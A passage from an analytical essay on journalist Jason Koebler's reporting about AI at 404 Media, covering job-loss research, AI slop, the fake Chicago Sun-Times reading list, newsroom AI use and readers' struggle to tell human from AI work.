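This is one man's testimony, and he leads a campaign. AFP (2025) reported similar conditions after speaking to Ephantus Kanyugi, who had to outline the wounds of dead people in photographs and had no mental health support. But Kanyugi is vice president of the same association, which had about 800 members at the time. The two accounts are strong evidence that such work exists, but they don't show how common it is. Koebler had the impression that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had done this work or knew someone who had. That is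 some evidence that the work is common, but he was there for only a few days, partly for a conference on AI and journalism.

### Job losses and the damage to the internet

In March 2026 Koebler criticized research on which workers AI might replace. Anthropic had just published a measure called "observed exposure", which combines what language models could theoretically do with data on how people use Claude, giving more weight to automated and work-related uses. In 404 Media's *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet*, he objected that the research left out two of the most popular uses of AI, making porn and making slop. He blamed these uses for hurting musicians, journalists, adult performers and small businesses, and chatbots for killing traffic to websites that once used advertising money to employ people. He called ignoring all this "malpractice".

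Koebler has found a real gap: a measure that matches AI's uses to job tasks can't detect a loss of readers. A recipe site might lay off its only writer because readers now get their recipes from a chatbot, even if the owner never considered using AI.

Koebler is less convincing on why the gap exists. He suggests that researchers are squeamish and that AI companies prefer to advertise "good" uses. Yet he concedes that people may use Claude for office work more than they use other tools, so slop could be scarce in Anthropic's data simply because Claude's users make less of it. The company has also been pessimistic about jobs. *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This prediction may also be advertising, since it makes the product sound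 very powerful.

His objection is weaker against research that counts jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. If a news site loses its audience to chatbots and stops hiring young writers, the employment figures fall whatever the cause.

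Koebler's argument gives no reason to think the 19 percent gap is wrong, but it could change what the gap means and how much harm it leaves out. Economists might mistake jobs lost through falling web traffic for jobs that AI took over directly. They might also underestimate the damage if it reaches jobs less exposed to AI, for example when a failing site lays off its event staff along with its writers. Self-employed YouTubers and adult performers may not appear in the data at all. The same economists' 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which cover employees.

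*Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* makes a more damaging criticism of an earlier Brynjolfsson paper. People who ask Claude to edit or translate something are not necessarily editors or translators, so their prompts don't reliably show which occupations AI affects. If the newer paper uses the same kind of data, some of its jobs may be in the wrong group.

Some economists do discuss slop, and Storm lists it among the subjects of his working paper *Russell's Teapot*. He also cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, in which around 80 percent of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. This seems to conflict with Koebler's remark in Los Angeles that companies were firing tens of thousands of people at once and saying that a robot had replaced them. Both could be true, since the survey counts firms, and a few very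 large employers can cut many jobs while most firms report no effect.

### AI's abilities and catastrophic risk

Koebler does not expect AI to go away. At the Los Angeles live show, he called it "undeniable" that AI is changing the world, citing the money going into it and the people losing their jobs. According to 404 Media's transcript, he also said that AI videos had become much harder to recognize over the previous few months. Koebler also appears to be the speaker who said that much of the most useful AI is not large language models.

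These remarks are mostly about AI's influence, and a technology can be influential by producing large amounts of junk. The public record of the podcast contains little about how well Koebler thinks the best models can do difficult work.

That is a weakness in his coverage, because slop comes from using AI as cheaply as possible. By late 2026 AI was also solving mathematics problems that had been open for decades, which someone who knew AI only through slop like Shrimp Jesus would not have expected. *The Year Math Changed Forever*, a November 2026 New Yorker article by Rivka Galchen that Longreads recommended, describes these results.

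His own reporting on reverse engineering supports the same conclusion. Rebuilding finished software takes considerable skill, and calling the results slop can hide an improvement in what AI can do.

Success in mathematics doesn't refute what he says about Facebook, though, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, while someone scrolling through Instagram has no comparable way to check a post. Better models could even make the doom loop worse, because people have less reason to visit the source when the answers are more reliable.

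Koebler has even less on record about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill enormous numbers of people or escape human control. His clearest statement is a sentence in the doom loop article, not on the podcast. He grants that AI is becoming more powerful, but accuses companies of trying to shift attention to the "supposed existential risk" of superintelligent AI when the tools they have already built threaten human labor. A staff column published six days earlier, Cole and colleagues' *Behind the Blog* (2026), has the headline "How to Talk About AI Doom". Cox wrote about 9/11 in it and Cole about Barbie, so Maiberg or Koebler probably wrote the part on AI, but that is not enough to attribute it to Koebler.

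"Supposed" suggests that he doubts the danger, but his sentence is about the companies' motives. They might well prefer discussing superintelligence to discussing copyright, but it could still be dangerous. To dismiss the risk, Koebler would need an argument about the systems themselves, and he doesn't give one there. He would also have to explain why people with no AI product to sell are worried, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

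## AI in journalism and the problem of trust

Publishers are losing readers to AI, and Koebler thinks it won't rescue them, though many of their executives hope it will. He made this case in July 2025 in 404 Media's *The Media's Pivot to AI Is Not Real*, which was also the basis for his podcast segment for subscribers that month.

### Why Koebler thinks AI will not save publishers

Executives mostly expect AI to let fewer people produce more. Koebler's main example is Business Insider, which laid off 21 percent of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, wrote in her letter about the cuts that over 70 percent of employees regularly used ChatGPT and that the goal was 100 percent. Some publishers also hope to earn money by licensing their articles to AI companies.

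Koebler replies that no newsroom can win by publishing more. Publishers used to get readers by gaming Google or catching a trend, but Koebler argues that spammers now do this more shamelessly than any newspaper could. The article's example is a child in Romania or Bangladesh who publishes 9,000 articles a day and doesn't care about facts. A newspaper is no closer to catching up if AI lets a reporter write six stories a week instead of five.

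This is a good argument against chasing clicks, but it doesn't apply to every way of saving money. A newspaper with loyal subscribers doesn't need to publish more than its competitors. If software halves the cost of its event listings, it can keep the savings, provided the listings are still accurate.

Koebler accepts that a licensing deal with an AI company is "a business move" but says it is unwise to depend on companies whose machines duplicate your work. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, defended Axios's deal with OpenAI to the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026, saying that if the payment seems fair, you take it. The two positions are compatible, since a payment can be worth taking even if a publisher couldn't survive on it. Richard Gingras, Google's former head of news, also thinks licensing will not save publishers, according to the newsletter writer Ulrike Langer.

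Koebler also doubts that chatbots will send publishers many readers. In nearly two years, ChatGPT had brought 404 Media about 1,600 pageviews and one paying subscriber, while Google had brought roughly 3 million visitors. But, as he acknowledges, 404 Media tries to stop ChatGPT from collecting its articles, so its numbers are a poor guide to what other sites can expect. He also cites a more useful figure from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which found that OpenAI collected 1,500 web pages for every visitor it sent to a website.

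Koebler wants publishers to show readers that people do the work and that it is worth paying for. He had given similar advice in *Declaring platform independence*, his forecast for 2025 on the journalism site Nieman Lab. He recommended reaching readers directly through email and RSS, explaining how reporters work, and publishing things that machines can't easily copy. He wrote that this openness had made people trust 404 Media more.

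That may well be true, but he offers no figures, and he is describing his own company. 404 Media began with four experienced reporters who already had a following from Vice. A local paper that covers zoning meetings has fewer possible subscribers and fewer stories that interest readers elsewhere. Koebler hopes other small newsrooms can copy the model, and some probably can, but it is much less clear that it could support the hundreds of people who work at a large newspaper.

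### A news site for $365.63

In June 2024, as a test of the low-cost end of the business, Maiberg hired a freelancer in Turkey through Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs. Maiberg described what he wanted and chose a layout, and two days later he had a working site called Prototype.Press. It ran on WordPress plugins and ChatGPT, as Molloy (2024) explains in *Packaged and Repackaged*, and was designed to attract visitors from Google searches and earn money from Google's ads.

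The site found, rewrote and published other outlets' stories without Maiberg's help. On Monday, 17 June, it published 53 articles. One copied a story about AI images in Google's search results that Maiberg had published on 404 Media that day, and did not credit him.

Prototype.Press's articles were short, in perfect English and, as far as Maiberg could tell, accurate, so readers would be unlikely to recognize it as an AI news site by its mistakes. The site lacked reporting of its own, but a reader who saw only one article could not easily notice that.

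The experiment shows that copying the news is cheap, but not that it makes money, because a site also needs visitors and Google may never send it any. In a passage quoted in *The Plagiarism Machine* (2024), Maiberg concludes that AI made the practice easier, faster and better, but that it predates AI because companies such as WordPress, Fiverr and Google had already built the tools for turning clicks into money.

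### The Chicago Sun-Times summer guide

Less than a year later, a real newspaper published something worse than Maiberg's site had. On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times ran "Heat Index", a 64-page summer section that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, according to PEN America's *AI-Generated Fake Book Reflects Danger to Journalism* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer had run the section a few days earlier.

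The list looked plausible because it named real authors. Koebler reported in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) that it recommended *Tidewater*, a supposed climate novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, a supposed thriller by Andy Weir about an AI that secretly becomes conscious. The first real book was the eleventh entry, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025). Other parts of the section quoted experts who appear to have been invented, according to a report in The Verge cited by The A.V. Club's *The Chicago Sun-Times, Philadelphia Inquirer fall victim to AI slop*.

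Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, told Koebler that he had used AI and failed to check the results. He repeated this to NPR in *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) and took all the blame. But his list passed through two companies before it reached readers. King Features, which belongs to the publisher Hearst, sold the section containing the list to the newspapers. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the Sun-Times' owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that nobody at the company had reviewed the section. In the follow-up article quoted by Willison (2025), Lim adds that the company had not usually reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher.

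The paper first responded, accurately, that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section. That was also the problem, because the cover carried the Sun-Times name and promised "Your guide to the best of summer". The paper later confirmed that its editors had not reviewed the insert, and Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive, apologized. The newsroom's union was furious that the section had appeared beside its members' work. In a statement quoted in Defector's *Chicago Sun-Times and Philadelphia Inquirer Publish Huge Summer Insert*, the union called the affair "slop syndication".

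Koebler explained the story on the podcast that week. The notes to 404 Media's *AI Slop Summer* call the guide "basically all AI-generated", but his first article says only that AI partially generated the reading list.

The guide shows what can go wrong when publishers try to fill pages cheaply. It is weaker evidence about newsrooms that adopt AI deliberately, because no editor in Chicago had decided to use it. Skipping review was an old habit, and a careless writer could have misled the paper without ChatGPT. Defector's *Journalism's Slop Crisis Started Long Before That AI-Generated Summer Insert* makes the broader point in its headline. But AI made it easy to produce ten convincing fake books at once, and some readers believed they were real. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, said in 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* that patrons later asked him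 for titles from the list.

### What 404 Media allows itself

At the 2026 live show, Koebler said that 404 Media uses AI in some ways, "but not generative AI". He gave Google's search and maps as examples, then described two habits of his own.

To investigate the people behind Facebook slop, Koebler had to get through hundreds of hours of Hindi videos. He used YouTube's automatic translation to get a rough idea of what they were about, then paid a person to translate the ones that seemed interesting. He also follows local arguments about Flock's license plate readers, which often take place in four-hour council meetings. He searches YouTube's automatic transcripts for "Flock" and watches only the relevant part. Cole added that 404 Media had hired translators for the Spanish edition of a printed zine about immigration raids and surveillance in Los Angeles. She said they would have needed to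 pay someone to check a machine translation anyway.

The stated rule doesn't quite fit this practice. Automatic translation produces new text, so it is at least closely related to generative AI, and Google now puts generated answers at the top of many searches. In practice, Koebler and Cole seem to let software help a reporter find something but require a person to check it before it reaches readers. They apply this rule consistently, and it is better than the stated one because it addresses the risk of publishing something false rather than the type of software used.

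Checking catches mistakes in what the software found, but it doesn't reveal what the software missed. If the automatic translation garbled the most revealing part of a Hindi video, Koebler may never have paid anyone to translate it. Still, his realistic alternative was to skip most of the videos.

The same rule would permit some of what Koebler cites in his article as an example of the media's enthusiasm for AI. In 2024 Hearst executives told staff about a tool called Assembly, which transcribes videos of public meetings, alerts reporters and links them to the transcript. This is close to what Koebler does by hand. Assembly also writes summaries, a feature that one of the panelists in Los Angeles disliked in the transcription service Otter because she wanted to decide for herself what was important in an interview. But reporters who use Assembly can ignore the summary and read the transcript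 instead.

The best case for wider use is that AI can enable reporting that nobody would otherwise do. Koebler's article suggests that AI saves journalists a "perhaps negligible amount of time", but he told the library audience that he could not watch four-hour meetings from 50 cities every week, which would take 200 hours. A small newspaper with one reporter and six town councils has the same problem, and searchable transcripts could help it at least as much as they help him.

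In October 2026 Langer described a more ambitious project at Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, which had made the Nazi party's membership files available through ChatGPT and Claude, with its own guardrails. A spammer can't easily reproduce exclusive data like this, so the project meets Koebler's test of work that machines can't copy. But it could still start the doom loop if people get used to consulting the files through a chatbot and have less reason to visit Der Spiegel.

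Langer's view of local news gives Koebler more support. She writes that AI has saved local newsrooms many hours, but most have used them to produce more commodity news, the routine stories that readers can get anywhere. She thinks they can't win that competition. She concludes only that they should use the time for something else, not that they should give up the tools. Koebler's argument about the business is compatible with her conclusion, though his tone often suggests otherwise.

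### The effort of checking what is real

Koebler also worries about readers. In 404 Media's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*, from May 2026, he describes constantly asking himself whether something is AI and whether he cares. He had begun doing this even on a Baltimore Orioles fan forum he had read for decades. One poster there predicted that an injured player would need 10 to 18 months to recover, then admitted the estimate came from AI.

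Koebler's main example is a podcast about taxes that he had followed for years. When the host began using phrases he associates with chatbots, he stopped listening to what she was saying, started wondering how much of it she had written, and then turned it off. In the article he only wonders whether she had used AI, but a few weeks later he told an audience in Los Angeles that she had used it.

The evidence for that is poor, because a familiar phrase can't show who wrote a script. While writing the article without AI, he typed a sentence beginning "It's not just", one of the best-known signs of chatbot prose. In a passage reproduced in Elezea's *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain* (2026), he says he deleted it and didn't know whether he had always written that way. Chatbots learned these habits from people, who may now be picking them up from chatbots.

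Koebler cites a Pew poll in which people said it was important to be able to recognize AI material, but most did not believe that they could. He also cites a study in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, which found that people judge writing more harshly when they know or believe that AI produced it, and that this prejudice is very hard to reduce. Neither result shows how often people guess correctly, but together they suggest that readers may mistake human writing for AI prose and judge it more harshly as a result.

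Some evidence suggests that people already doubt real material. When Koebler asked friends and relatives for examples of Facebook slop, a few sent him human-made pictures. He thinks they found it safer to dismiss a real image than to be fooled by a fake one. They were only a handful of people, and he had just asked them to look for fakes, so their responses are weak evidence of how often others make the same mistake.

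Reporters also have to do this checking. In *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (October 2026), Koebler described dozens of AI-written tips the site had received over several months. Many came from people with ordinary technical problems whom ChatGPT had told to contact journalists. One man emailed to complain about his unreliable ChatGPT assistant, "Captain NORBERTA". The assistant had written the email, which came with a "verified evidence appendix".

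Some of the tips were worth investigating, so Koebler can't delete them all. AI also helped some of the senders. A man in Russia had lost 13 years of photos when Instagram banned him. He discussed the problem with ChatGPT in Russian, and it wrote to Koebler for him in English.

### When a fake feels true

Fact-checking matters less to viewers who don't care whether a video is real. Thomas noticed this in the comments under the fake videos of firefighters carrying baby bears to safety from the Los Angeles fires. When someone pointed out that a video was AI, others replied that the scene was surely happening somewhere, or that the maker was raising awareness. He saw the same reaction to fake videos of protests against immigration raids. Commenters believed that one building was burning down while he was standing outside it and it was fine.

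Thomas concluded that the argument was now about what feels real rather than about facts. He may be right about these commenters, but he gave no count, and people who defend a video in public are probably more attached to it than those who scroll past. If Koebler is right about the zombie internet, some of the commenters may not have been people.

Mixing truth with invention makes this defense easier. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels that summarize real developments in the war in Ukraine alongside events that never happened. According to EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026), a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, on his way to a transport plane filled social media feeds on 3 January 2026. American forces had in fact captured him.

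Four days later Koebler told podcast listeners that over the holidays users had been getting Grok to make sexualized images of women and girls without their consent. Indicator reports in *YouTube CEO promises to tackle AI slop* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate checked 20,000 randomly chosen images Grok had made around New Year and found that almost 13,000 were sexualized. According to the notes to 404 Media's *The People Tracking America's AI Data Centers*, the hosts went on to discuss a "breakdown in the information ecosystem".

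Grok's images belong in a discussion of what AI is doing to the internet, but they are a different problem from the Maduro picture. A fake news photograph misleads only people who believe it, while a fake nude can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Better detection would therefore do little for her.

### Will people keep wanting human work?

Koebler himself at first failed to notice AI-generated videos. He often falls asleep to history videos on YouTube, and one night in 2025 the narrator woke him by going "FEEEEEEEE". He took out his headphones and went back to sleep. He realized only later, in the daytime, that this video and many similar ones in his recommendations were AI-generated. The one that woke him had 2.3 million views, he wrote in 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube*.

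Pete Kelly, who makes history videos for YouTube, told Koebler that someone using AI can finish in a day what takes a person six months, and that the results are often inaccurate. Koebler made a subtler criticism on the podcast, which Greenhalgh transcribed in *404 Media podcast on generative AI and epistemology*. He said the best human channels tell viewers when experts disagree, such as when one dates a ruin to a period that another thinks impossible, while the AI videos cite no sources and leave out the disagreement. A viewer who knows nothing about medieval peasants could still notice these omissions, so looking for them is more practical than hunting for errors.

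But some people play these videos for background noise rather than history. In *People Are Going To Sleep While Listening To AI-Generated Trash On YouTube*, Saleem admits to using the same kind of video this way, knowing that it is AI, and says it works fairly well. Similarly, the Columbia Journalism Review reported in February 2026 that readers who ask AI about current events keep asking even though they know the answers are imperfect.

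Cole's hope that audiences will keep wanting human creators is most convincing where the person is part of the appeal, as with adult performers whose fans care what they had for breakfast. Jackson sees something similar among subscribers to Aftermath, the worker-owned games site she co-owns, who like being certain that people wrote the articles. These are good reasons to expect human work to survive, though both examples involve people who already pay for it.

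The panel's story about the video game *Arc Raiders* is more ambiguous. Its developers used AI voices for some minor lines, then promised to replace them with human actors once the game was making a lot of money. That suggests players prefer actors, or at least that developers think so. But the AI voices had not stopped the game from becoming a hit.

Thomas expects a divided market, in which some people pay for a guarantee that a human made something and everyone else gets slop. He thinks society already accepts this for people who don't read English well, which is why he admired 404 Media's decision to pay for a proper Spanish translation. Koebler also expects fully human work to survive in "a sea of AI-generated content". A site like 404 Media could do quite well in that market, but people who can't afford a subscription would still get their news from AI-generated content.
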